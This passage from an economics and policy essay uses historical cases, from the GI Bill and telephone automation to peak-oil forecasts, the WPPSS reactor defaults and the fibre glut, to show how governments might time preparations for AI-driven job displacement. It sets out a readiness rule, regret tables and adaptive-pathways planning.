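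Planners also misjudged the scale of the problem. In August 1945 the government's reconversion office warned that 8 million people could be out of work by the following spring. Unemployment in 1946 averaged under 4%, or a little over 2 million people, because households had saved during the war and wanted to spend. Veterans drew less than a fifth of the money set aside for the weekly payments. Far more veterans than expected took up education or training, eventually almost 8 million, and Congress loosened the rules in December 1945 to let more of them in.

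The forecast was badly wrong, but the law cost little where the need didn't appear and expanded where demand was high. Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act too early on AI, they may entrench measures that don't work. That risk is lower for a benefit that people claim only when they need it than for a training scheme with a fixed number of places.

This case has no comparison group, so nobody can say how many veterans would have found work without the GI Bill. The postwar boom probably did more than the law to keep unemployment low. But employers dismissed large numbers of women from wartime factory jobs, and local officials and colleges, especially in the South, denied many Black veterans the law's benefits.

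### What the cases imply for lead times

Of these groups, only the German coal workers had more than nine years' usable warning, because the government chose the date. Telephone operators had two or three years at most, which is about enough time for a ministry that already has a working payment system and needs only an ordinary law. The soldiers got help in time because Congress legislated before it knew the date.

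The cases also suggest that help has to last longer than most programmes do. Two years of wage insurance, for example, can't cover losses that last a decade or more. Older operators were still worse off after ten years, and many factory workers were in worse jobs after almost 20. American workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn less than similar workers for the rest of their careers, as Autor and colleagues note in their reviews of earlier research, and the loss is greater if it happens in a recession. Employment in American coal regions was still depressed more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980.

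A ministry should therefore track the people who lost their jobs as well as the number of jobs in their area. If it had counted only jobs in 2019, it would have concluded that the places most exposed to Chinese imports had recovered, and it might have ended support for people who had not recovered.

Where there is enough notice, an employer can avoid some layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The notice it needs depends on turnover:

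**years of notice = log(share of jobs that will remain) ÷ log(1 − share of staff who leave each year)**

An employer that stopped replacing staff who leave would halve its workforce in about 1.4 years if 40% left each year, as at the telephone exchanges, in 3.1 years if 20% left and in 6.6 years if 10% left. Two or three years' notice would therefore help a call centre with high turnover much more than an accounts department where people stay for decades.

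Shrinking this way protects existing staff by cutting hiring. The telephone case suggests that young people can cope with that if other employers are hiring. They may not be able to cope if AI reduces entry-level hiring in many occupations at once, or during a recession.

### Whether AI will move faster

AI may be harder to adjust to than mechanical telephone switching was, mainly because it could affect many occupations at once. Young women who would have become operators found work as typists and secretaries, often in industries that had never employed them. Typing and secretarial jobs are now among those that AI can most easily take over. Mechanical switching also needed new equipment at every exchange and a new telephone in every home, while an office can start using AI through software it already has.

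Firms have usually adopted inventions slowly, as factories did with electricity. AT&T first automated switching where its network had grown so large that manual switching was very expensive. Employers may likewise adopt AI once it is profitable, rather than as soon as it works. Feigenbaum and Gross say that mechanical switching only replaced operators, while AI may help some workers do more. They think few individual uses of AI would affect as many workers as mechanical switching did, and that most jobs now at risk would disappear less abruptly.

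Both arguments can be right, because workers are affected by how fast their own employer changes, even if the country as a whole changes slowly. Mechanical switching took almost 60 years to spread, but when a city switched over, most of its operators' jobs disappeared overnight. A company that replaces its customer service staff with AI doesn't have to get a regulator's approval or hand out telephones, as telephone companies did, so its staff could have much less than two years' warning. In the US, they may get only the 60 days' notice required by law.

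A planner can rely more on the recovery times, which probably depend less on the technology than on workers' ages and skills and on who else is hiring locally. Autor, Dorn and Hanson presume that losing a job does as much lasting harm whether the cause is trade or technology, and the older telephone operators' experience fits that. If AI displaced people in many occupations at once, the job market would be more like that of a recession, and ten years could be too short an estimate of recovery time.

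## Planning times and forecast errors in past infrastructure programmes

In the early 2000s, oil planners were preparing for a peak in world oil production that they thought certain but could not date. Many geologists expected world output to rise to a maximum and then decline, as the output of a single oil field does. In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) worked out for the US Department of Energy how early preparations would have to start. The forecasts they collected put the peak anywhere from 2006 to after 2025, and one forecaster did not foresee a peak.

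### Preparing for a peak in oil output

Because the date of the peak was unknown, *Peaking of World Oil Production* compares crash programmes begun 20 years before it, ten years before it and when it occurs.

Their model gives each remedy a delay, during which it has no effect, and then a steady yearly gain. For example, they assumed that a plant that turns coal into liquid fuel would take four years to open, and that companies could then open five a year, each producing 100,000 barrels a day. Heavy oil from Canada and Venezuela would start to help after three years, and its contribution would grow by 0.8 million barrels a day each year. The other remedies were more efficient vehicles, liquid fuel made from natural gas, and carbon dioxide injected into ageing oil fields.

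The shortfall would also grow. The study assumed that output would peak at 100 million barrels a day and then fall by 2% a year, while demand would keep rising by 2% a year. Ten years after the peak, demand would be 122 million barrels a day and ordinary wells would supply 82 million, leaving a gap of 40 million. The table totals what the remedies would supply by then, in millions of barrels a day.

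| Crash programme begins | Supplied or saved ten years after the peak | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| Ten years before | 34.6 | 5.6 |
| 20 years before | 55.6 | Nothing |

The paper's own total for a programme's first ten years is a little higher, at 15 to 20 million barrels a day. The paper concludes that only a programme begun 20 years early could avoid a shortage over the following two decades. On the figures above, even that programme would start to fall behind near the end of that period.

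The 2005 report *Peaking of World Oil Production* compared two dates for the peak from official US projections, 2016 and 2037, and found 2016 much more credible. If that was right, work to avoid any shortage had to start by 1996, nine years before the report was published. The report also assumed that governments would approve everything overnight, so a real programme would have needed even longer.

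### The peak that did not come on schedule

The forecast decline in world oil output was modelled on that of the United States, where output had been falling since 1970. American output rose again from 2008, after companies learned to extract oil from dense shale by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. Production of this "tight" oil grew from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2010 to 8.9 million in 2024, according to Oilfield Technology's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore contiguous US production*. World crude output was nearly 14% higher in 2018 than in 2005, according to Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. The US produced a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country*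 (2026).

The "shale oil" that the 2005 report sets aside as not ready is a different resource from the oil produced in the boom. It is a rock that has to be heated before it yields any oil. The report mentions horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, the techniques behind the boom, only in a list of ways to get more out of existing fields, and gives them no share in any scenario.

Their chapter on natural gas has proved less accurate. They cited a 1999 government forecast that American output would reach 27 trillion cubic feet by 2020 as an example of misplaced optimism, and judged that North American output was "now almost certainly in decline". The US produced 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025.

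For several years, though, the pessimists looked right. *The death of peak oil*, by the economist James Hamilton on Econbrowser, looks back at the analyst Daniel Yergin's 2005 prediction that the world would be able to produce 101 million barrels of oil a day by 2010. At the end of 2012 it was producing 89 million. More than half of the increase since 2005 was biofuels and liquids from natural gas, and the price of oil had almost doubled. A planner who had prepared for scarcity would have felt vindicated until about 2014, when prices collapsed.

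*Peaking of World Oil Production* (2005) has held up better on how long a remedy takes than on the date of the peak. Tight oil added about 8 million barrels a day in 14 years, which is what the report projected for heavy oil, its largest remedy, 13 years into a crash programme. Nobody planned the shale boom as a response to the peak, and it still took more than a decade to matter on a world scale.

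The report's lead times were sound, but acting on them in 2005 would probably have been a mistake. A lead time shows how early to start if a change is coming on a given date, but it is not evidence that the change is coming. Long lead times increase the risk of such mistakes because planners must commit based on the earliest forecasts, which tend to be the least accurate.

Hirsch and his co-authors answered this in a shorter article, *Peaking Oil Production*, in Issues in Science and Technology. It called the two risks asymmetric, since acting too soon would mean only "a relatively modest misallocation of resources" while acting too late would bring severe hardship. But the full report put the sums involved at "literally trillions of dollars". By 2015, a programme begun in 2005 would have built about 30 plants to make fuel from coal. The report accepted processes that could make fuel for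 up to $50 a barrel in 2004 money, or about $63 in 2015 money. American crude averaged about $49 in 2015. The report estimated that coal plants could make fuel for $30 to $35, so the best plants might have survived, but the programme's own fuel would have pushed the price of oil down further.

More efficient cars would have saved their owners money whether or not the peak came. The asymmetry argument is much stronger for such remedies than for plants that are profitable only in a shortage, but the paper applied it to the whole programme.

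### Power stations for demand that never came

The oil programme stayed on paper. In the 1970s American electricity planners faced similar arithmetic and did build.

For 25 years, electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had doubled roughly every ten years, and dams had met it cheaply. By the late 1960s the region was running out of good rivers to dam. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' output, and its customers planned 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990. The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a group of public utilities whose largest finished project was a single power station, took on five of the reactors.

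The case for the last two plants, 4 and 5, was based on forecasts by the region's utilities. Financial History magazine lists the forecasts they made in successive years for average demand in 1981–82.

| Forecast made in | Forecast for 1981–82 (megawatts) | Excess over actual demand of 15,105 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 27% |
| 1977 | 17,789 | 18% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 7% |

The 1974 error came to about 4,100 megawatts. Plants 4 and 5 would have produced 2,500 at full power.

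According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the forecasts were partly circular. Bonneville forecast demand for many small utilities, which passed the figures to a trade group, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. Most forecasters extended past growth and assumed that customers would pay more for power without using less. But the cost of building the plants pushed up electricity prices, which slowed the growth in demand that was supposed to justify construction. Utilities had expected demand to grow 7% a year in the 1970s, but it grew 4%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). By then, forecasters expected 2% a year for the rest of the century.

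Better evidence was available before utilities committed to Plants 4 and 5. A separate study commissioned by Seattle predicted that people would use less power as prices rose and that saving energy could replace new plants. The city council turned down a share of the two plants in July 1976, the same month that 88 other utilities signed up. Bonneville had been warning those utilities that shortages would come by the mid-1980s, and it withheld until October a consultant's finding that saving power could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear plants.

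Eighty-eight utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for Plants 4 and 5 of the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), which required them to pay even if the plants were never finished. The estimated cost of all five WPPSS nuclear plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, by which time 45 cents of every dollar WPPSS borrowed went on interest. WPPSS abandoned Plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts, and in August WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Bondholders eventually got back about ten cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

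WPPSS finished only one of the five reactors. Bonneville had guaranteed Plants 1 and 3, so its customers will be paying for them until 2044. They paid $87 million in 2020.

Advance contracts protect a builder against one customer's mistake, but much less against a mistake that all the customers share. Utilities had signed for the entire output of Plants 4 and 5 before WPPSS issued the long-term bonds. They had all relied on the same forecast, so they stopped needing the power at the same time and then went to court together. The same limit applies to the advance leases that now reassure planners about data centres.

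### Forecasters who overcorrected

The Northwest was an extreme case of a national error. In the late 1970s some forecasters expected US electricity demand to grow by about 6% a year over the following decade, according to NREL, the government's renewable energy laboratory. It grew by about 2.6% a year, for a total rise of about 29% instead of 79%. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) note in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that the industry's reliability council, NERC, cut its projected growth rate every year from 1974 on, yet its forecasts still proved too high.

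The error then changed direction, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball*. It compares the council's forecasts from 1983 onwards with actual growth in summer peak demand, and every forecast that could be checked was too low.

American utilities are raising their forecasts again. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five-year forecast of growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years, mostly because of data centres. Electricity use is forecast to grow 5.7% a year, close to the figure that proved so wrong in the 1980s. This doesn't prove that today's forecasts are also too high, because they start from customers' requests, whereas forecasters in the 1970s extended a trend. The weakness of this method is that developers ask for more connections than they will use, as the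 Texas queue suggests.

In *The Path Along the Ridge* (1983), the political scientist Kai Lee argued for preparing for a wide range of electricity demand instead of the likeliest figure, because no available forecasting method was accurate enough to justify ordering a plant a decade ahead. He calculated that if demand growth in the Northwest differed from the forecast by only 0.3 percentage points a year, the gap would equal the output of a large nuclear plant in less than 15 years. Bonneville's own low and high forecasts were 1.5 points apart.

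Planners in the region adopted much of this. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Payment of Preconstruction and Investigation Expenses to Sponsors* (1992) describes the agency's later policy of holding options on a range of projects. Bonneville could pay for sites, licences and design, then decide separately whether to build. The region's 1991 power plan also called for shorter lead times and for adding supply in small amounts. These changes reduced the cost of forecast errors. A developer can take a similar approach today by securing land and a grid study for several sites and building on one, though this lengthens the queue for other developers.

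### Fibre and electric motors

Telephone and internet companies made a similar mistake with optical fibre in the late 1990s. People in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown that fast briefly in the mid-1990s, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

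Companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the higher traffic forecast. Analysts in 2001 and 2002 estimated that less than 3% of American long-distance fibre capacity was in use. If traffic doubled every year, a network that was 3% full would fill in about five years, provided its capacity stayed fixed. But capacity kept growing because equipment makers found ways to send more data down each strand. Prices collapsed, and the network builders Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

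Demand for that fibre did arrive, but several years later than its builders had expected and after their loans had come due. Much of the fibre later carried video and cloud computing for owners who had often bought it cheaply. AI companies that make the same error can expect to recover less, because fibre stays useful for decades and chips are outdated within a few years.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast for a decade.

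Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, but owners had little reason to scrap old buildings that still worked, and engineers needed years to learn the new layouts. David attributed about half of the speed-up in productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these smaller motors.

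Power companies earned income from lighting and trams during the 40 years that factories took to reorganise around electric motors. If offices take as long to reorganise around AI, today's chips will wear out before the big productivity gains come, and AI companies will have to pay for the chips with income from simpler uses such as coding and customer service.

David warned against taking the parallel with computers too far. Still, even though the technology worked and the forecast of its importance was right, anyone who had planned for economy-wide effects within ten years would have been decades early.

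### Building in an emergency

In each of these programmes, planners committed too early. The usual argument against starting early is that people can build very fast when they must, and there is good evidence that they can.

In 1941 the first Liberty ship, a standard American cargo vessel, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 shipyards were typically finishing one in about six weeks, and they built more than 2,700 by the end of the war. They did it by repeating one simple design and welding together large sections made elsewhere.

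The Liberty ship was slow even for its time because it used an old type of steam engine, as the navy needed the modern ones. Hundreds of the welded wartime ships developed serious cracks and a few broke in two, which engineers later traced partly to steel that turned brittle in cold water. The programme also had a head start, because the British and American governments were already paying for new shipyards in early 1941, months before the United States entered the war.

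South Africa built a coal-to-fuel plant, Sasol Three, in just over three years after the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 cut off oil supplies. Hirsch and colleagues treat this as the fastest anyone could hope for. The plant was nearly a copy of the neighbouring Sasol Two, and the same experienced people worked on it. The government also skipped the site search, environmental reviews and public comment that would normally come first.

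In 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, German Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced terminals for importing liquefied natural gas. The first opened at Wilhelmshaven on 17 December, less than ten months later. A conventional terminal on land takes several years to build. Germany instead rented ships that can store the liquid and turn it back into gas, so builders needed only a jetty and a pipeline. Energy companies had also been studying a terminal at Wilhelmshaven for years.

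Germany's parliament passed a law that let authorities waive environmental impact assessments for the floating terminals and shortened the time for objections. The government's cost estimate rose from about €3 billion to almost €10 billion, and in 2023 the terminals supplied only about 7% of the country's gas imports. Ministers defended the terminals as insurance against another cut in supply, and Germany got through the winter without rationing gas.

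AI infrastructure shares some of the conditions behind these cases. Data centre halls are nearly identical, and companies can raise very large sums. They have also made use of what already exists, as Germany did. xAI, for example, fitted Colossus into a disused factory in 122 days.

AI infrastructure lacks other conditions that helped these programmes. Governments accepted the risk of losses from overbuilding the wartime shipyards and the German terminals, but a private developer's lenders may not. Voters will more readily accept fewer environmental checks to keep their homes heated than to open a company's data centre sooner, as the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis suggests. Germany also saved time by using existing ships, but there is no comparable stock of spare gas turbines.

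For the 1 GW campus with a five-year grid connection, emergency powers could speed up the permits and the utility's studies and move the campus up the queue for transformers, but they could not increase the number of transformers that existing factories have the capacity to make. A government that wanted the option of building at wartime speed in 2031 would have to pay for the factories first, as Britain and the United States did in early 1941.

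## Calculating when to start

The oil planners of 2005 knew how long their remedies would take, and they argued that acting too soon would do less harm than acting too late. To set a starting date, a planner also needs the probability that oil production will peak by a given year. The date then follows from a short calculation.

### The readiness rule

Suppose a preparation costs c in upkeep, staff and interest on the money spent for each year it stands ready but unused. Once the change has arrived, each year without the preparation costs D. Let r be the date the preparation is ready, and F(r) the probability that the change arrives by then.

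expected cost = c × (expected years early) + D × (expected years late)

Moving the readiness date back a year saves c if the change still hasn't come, and adds D if it has:

effect of one more year = D × F(r) − c × (1 − F(r))

Expected cost is lowest where that effect is zero:

**F(r) = c ÷ (c + D)**

**latest start date = r − lead time**

If a year of being unprepared after the change arrives costs nine times as much as a year of being ready before it does, a planner should be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the change has arrived. That threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Discounting the future doesn't alter it, because both costs fall in the same year.

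D is the harm that the preparation would have prevented, which can be much smaller than the harm the change does. For example, a ministry might expect 30,000 office workers to be displaced each year (the figures are invented). If a payment system is worth $6,000 to each worker, after allowing for the cost to taxpayers, D is $180 million. Keeping the system ready costs $20 million a year, so D is nine times c. Training might raise each worker's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the smaller of the two gains found for AI-exposed workers in the American programme. D would then be $120 million in the first year, only three times c if teachers and empty places cost $40 million a year. The ministry should therefore have the payments ready before the courses, although both are for the same people.

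Whoever does the calculation also decides whose losses to count. A finance ministry that counts only the losses to its own budget will set a low value for D, because displaced workers bear most of that loss.

### Dates from the illustrative distribution

The table applies the rule to the illustrative distribution for office work, which combines fast, middle and slow readings of the evidence.

| Cost of a late year | Arrival chance at readiness | Ready by the end of | Start by the end of, four-year lead time | Start by the end of, two-year lead time |
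|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times an idle year | 10% | 2029 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 3 times | 25% | 2031 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Equal | 50% | 2036 | 2032 | 2034 |

The planner in the first row should have started a year ago, but starting now is the best remaining choice. Being ready at the end of 2030 instead of 2029 adds only about 0.4c to the expected cost, because the saving on idle time offsets most of the added risk. Another year's delay would add about 1.1c more, and the year after that about 1.8c. A planner who has just missed the date has no reason to give up or to spend heavily to recover a few months.

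Cutting the lead time from four years to two moves each start date two years later but does not change the readiness dates. The planner in the first row, who was a year overdue, now has a year left before the start date.

The ratio affects how much the choice of forecast matters. The forecasts of a reader who leans fast and one who leans slow reach 10% only about two years apart. With a ratio of three, though, the first wants to be ready in late 2030 and the second in late 2034, about four years apart.

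### Starting on arrival or on a warning

The rule sets one start date today and never revises it, but a sensible ministry that had planned to start in 2032 would start at once if displacement came in 2029. This suggests another plan, which is to build nothing until the change arrives and accept being late by the full lead time. That plan costs nothing if the change never comes.

The next table compares the two, using the same distribution and counting costs to the end of 2046. The figures are multiples of c. In the "rule" columns, the planner starts on the rule's date, or on arrival if that is sooner. In the first row, the rule's date has already passed if the lead time is four years, so the planner starts now.

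| Cost of a late year | Four-year lead time: rule | Four-year lead time: start on arrival | Two-year lead time: rule | Two-year lead time: start on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times an idle year | 10.3 | 25.2 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| 3 times | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Equal | 5.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

With a ratio of nine, preparing in advance is cheaper for either lead time. When the costs are equal, a planner who starts in 2032 can expect to pay nearly twice as much as one who waits for the change, so the rule gives the wrong date for anyone who can start when the change arrives. With a ratio of three, the two plans cost almost the same if the lead time is four years, but waiting is much cheaper if it is two. A shorter lead time can therefore make waiting the better choice.

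A reliable signal two years before the change has the same effect as shortening the lead time by two years, so the last column applies. A false alarm would add some idle years.

But the lead time also includes the time it takes to notice the change and decide what to do. If that adds a year and a half to the four-year lead time, the 8.4 in the middle row becomes 11.2, and waiting is clearly the worse plan, even though the odds and the costs haven't changed.

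### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that the planner learns only whether the change has come. Better evidence might arrive in the meantime, and economists have worked out how much that possibility should delay an investment.

McDonald and Siegel start from the fact that some investments can't be undone. They use the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can still build next year if it waits, but it can't get the wetland back once it builds. Investing gives up the chance to decide later, which has value, so benefits slightly above costs aren't a good enough reason to go ahead. McDonald and Siegel found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach standard. In their account,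 more uncertainty generally means a longer wait.

That result assumes that an investor can act on good news immediately. A firm that needs six years to build a power station can't, because if it waits for good news before starting, it won't sell any electricity for another six years. Bad news does less harm if the firm can limit its loss by closing or abandoning the project. Waiting therefore becomes more costly and less protective as construction time grows.

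In 1987 Saman Majd and Pindyck studied projects that firms can build only at a limited speed, and found that uncertainty had large effects on when to invest. Milne and Whalley (2000), in *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'*, showed that this analysis had left out a necessary condition, and that long building times weaken the effect of uncertainty once the condition is included. In a working paper on the same model, Milne concludes that simply comparing discounted benefits and costs, which ignores the value of waiting, is sometimes a suitable guide.

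Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange went further in 1996 and found cases in which more uncertainty brings investment forward. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found an error that affected all their numerical results and argued that some of their conclusions had to change. Bar-Ilan and Strange already knew of the error.

Later models, solved in other ways, support the main idea. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that pays one rate for each unit of demand it can't meet and another for each unit of capacity it doesn't use, much like D and c. When a plant took one year to build, uncertainty made the company wait. When it took eight years, uncertainty hardly mattered, and with plausible figures it made the company invest slightly sooner. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty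 Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworks the 1996 model to allow an exact solution. In that version, if the lag is long enough, a little uncertainty raises investment and a lot lowers it.

The reversal is a weak basis for starting early. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014) reviewed these models in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* and noted that the reversal occurs only in a specific range of cases and is very small. In one set of simulations, increasing uncertainty about demand fivefold moved the point at which the company invests by only 1%. A long construction time does, however, remove much of the usual reason to delay.

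In their own model, a mistake about the long-run trend in demand does much more harm than a mistake about how much demand fluctuates if a project takes a long time to build, and the opposite is true for a quick project. A utility planning a ten-year transmission line should therefore study the AI timeline and how much compute customers will eventually want, and largely ignore the swings in a single year's orders. Aid and colleagues also note that competition destroys the value of waiting, since a rival may take the customers first. This applies more to data centre developers than to ministries.

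The illustrative distribution can show the same effect, even though the readiness rule concerns a single event and these models describe demand that drifts up and down. Suppose that one more year of evidence would show for certain whether the fast, middle or slow reading is right. A planner with a four-year lead time and a ratio of three, who would otherwise start at the end of 2027, can wait until the end of 2028 and then choose. Waiting lowers the expected cost from 8.3c to 6.3c. Most of the saving comes from the slow reading, in which the planner avoids about a decade of paying for something nobody needs.

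A planner with a ratio of nine should start now. Waiting a year for the same perfect evidence raises the expected cost from 10.3c to 10.5c, because an extra year of being late is so expensive in the fast reading. Real evidence will be much less conclusive, so waiting would help the first planner less and hurt the second more.

### The argument from unequal costs

People who favour early preparation often argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing for something that comes late or not at all. Sarma and colleagues compare the two outcomes. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators might have to improvise. If it arrived in 2050 after governments had begun preparing in the 2020s, they would have trained technical staff and learned to evaluate AI systems earlier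 than necessary, but both would still have been useful.

On the other hand, a rule written too early can do harm that rarely shows up in a budget. It can burden start-ups more than large companies that can afford lawyers, keep developers from releasing open models, or hinder the use of today's AI for defence. Some researchers will drop projects because of it, and nobody can count the discoveries they would have made.

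The readiness rule can't settle this dispute, but it shows what each side has to prove. If being late is worse than being early, it follows only that D is larger than c, so the planner should be ready before the chance of arrival reaches 50%. On the illustrative distribution, that could mean any date up to the end of 2036. An advocate who wants work to begin now has to argue for a particular ratio between D and c, which takes evidence about what the preparation would achieve.

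Without that discipline, the argument can justify ever earlier starts. With a ratio of 99, the planner should be ready when the chance of arrival is 1%, which on the same distribution is the spring of 2027, and should have started in the spring of 2023. A larger disaster gives an even earlier date. The same argument applies to pandemics, solar storms and war, and a government can't prepare for all of them at once. When money is short, c has to include what the money would have achieved elsewhere, which lowers the ratio and makes the date later.

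Hidden costs make the start date later too. If the ministry with a ratio of nine had overlooked two-thirds of the true cost of preparing early, its real ratio would be three. It should then be ready at the end of 2031 instead of 2029, and with a four-year lead time it could wait another year before starting. A ministry can just as easily err in the other direction by underestimating D. Counting only a year of lost income would do this, since older telephone operators were still worse off ten years after their exchanges converted.

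Sarma and colleagues accept the argument in the case of security, where they think being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too soon. They don't extend it to every policy. For preparations that are useful in any case, such as a benefit payment system, c may be close to zero, and the case for starting now hardly depends on AI. A rule that restricts an industry requires a much better estimate of D.

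### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The rule needs an arrival distribution, but sometimes a government's advisers can't agree on one, or on the model that should produce it. This situation is known as deep uncertainty. The government can then compare its choices by their regret, which is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the choice that would have been best, given when the change actually came. A cautious planner picks the choice whose worst possible regret is smallest.

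The table does this for a preparation with a four-year lead time, when each year it is late costs nine times as much as each year it sits idle. It counts costs to the end of 2046. Under the second choice, the planner starts sooner if the change arrives before the end of 2030.

| Choice | Change comes at the end of 2029 | Change comes at the end of 2036 | No change by the end of 2046 | Worst regret | Worst regret if a late year costs 3 times as much |
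|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 4c | 16c | **16c** | 16c |
| Start at the end of 2030 | 27c | 0 | 12c | 27c | 12c |
| Start on arrival | 27c | 34c | 0 | 34c | **10c** |

If the change comes at the end of 2029, a planner who starts now is one year late, which costs 9c. Either of the other choices makes the planner four years late and costs 36c, a regret of 27c. If there is no change by the end of 2046, a planner who started now has paid for 16 idle years, while one who chose to start on arrival has paid nothing.

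Starting now gives the smallest worst regret when the ratio is nine, and waiting for the change gives the smallest when it is three. The calculation that used probabilities also favored starting now at a ratio of nine, but it found the two plans almost equal at a ratio of three.

A planner doesn't need explicit probabilities here but does need judgement, because the result depends on which futures go into the table. If the table included a future in which the ministry paid for an unused preparation until 2066, the worst regrets for a ratio of nine would be 36c, 32c and 34c, and starting at the end of 2030 would come out best. Anyone who dismisses that future as absurd is already judging it improbable. In practice a ministry would close an unused programme long before 2066, and deciding now when to review it would reduce the worst regret of starting early.

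## Deciding what to do now, what to prepare and what to leave

A planner can split most preparations into parts and decide separately whether to start each part now, later or when the change arrives, because the parts don't all need the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on the AI timeline. Some are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for working with other countries.

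Other policies make sense only on particular timelines. Strict safety rules for AI companies in the next few years make sense if timelines are short, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if they are longer. A ministry that does nothing because the forecasts disagree is therefore acting as if the later forecasts were right.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend that governments fund research, training and infrastructure continuously, because stopping and starting with each new forecast is expensive. This advice suits research better than power stations, as the Pacific Northwest's unfinished reactors showed.

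Jobs policy needs a middle group of measures, between those to take now and those to leave, because a government can often wait to activate support but not to create it. The government prepares these measures without yet using them. Two methods from long-range planning help decide which measures belong in this group.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described an approach, now called robust decision making, that starts with a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then design a plan to suit it.

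The analysts and the decision-makers first settle what counts as failure, which actions are available and which facts are uncertain. A computer model then tests the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain facts. The analysts search the results for the few conditions that separate the failures from the successes, and the decision-makers change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They don't have to judge how likely the remaining failures are until the end, and that is a much narrower question than when AI will transform work.

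RAND researchers applied the method to the long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that its costs would rise sharply mainly if rainfall declined, climate change affected imported water more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

A ministry can do a small version by hand. Suppose it starts building a payment system now that takes four years to finish and can serve 30,000 displaced workers a year. In this invented example, displacement begins at the end of 2029, 2031 or 2036, it affects 15,000, 30,000 or 90,000 people a year, and the project either finishes on time or slips by two years. That makes 18 possible futures. The ministry decides it can tolerate being up to a year late, because people can live on existing benefits for that long.

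The plan fails in eight of the 18 futures. In six of them there are 90,000 claimants, and in the other two the project slips and displacement comes in 2029. Guaranteeing that the project finishes on time would still leave six failures. Designing the system to handle three times as many people would leave three, and doing both would leave none. If the ministry can afford only one of these measures, it should probably pay for the larger capacity.

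The count of eight out of 18 depends on which futures the planner includes, as a regret table does, so it isn't a probability. The method is most useful for finding which assumption a plan depends on.

### Mapping the choices that stay open

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues published dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method designed for problems such as Dutch flood protection. It puts actions in order and shows when planners must choose between them.

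For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goal, such as a particular rise in sea level. Haasnoot and colleagues call such a condition a tipping point. Because it is a condition and not a date, it stays the same when forecasts change, and planners use each scenario to estimate when they would reach it. They list the actions that could take over at that point and draw them on a chart like an underground railway map, with transfer stations where one action can replace another. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones. Planners then choose a route, prepare what they would need to switch to another, and monitor the conditions.

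Suppose an existing benefit system can handle 30,000 displaced workers a year, and expanding it takes two years. If annual job losses exceed that capacity at the end of 2030, the ministry must decide to expand by the end of 2028, and if they exceed it at the end of 2040, by the end of 2038. The ministry uses the same subtraction that gives a latest start date, but repeats it whenever the evidence changes.

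### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are a well-known example of this kind of planning. A North Sea flood killed more than 300 people in England in 1953, and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, first operated 29 years later, in 1982.

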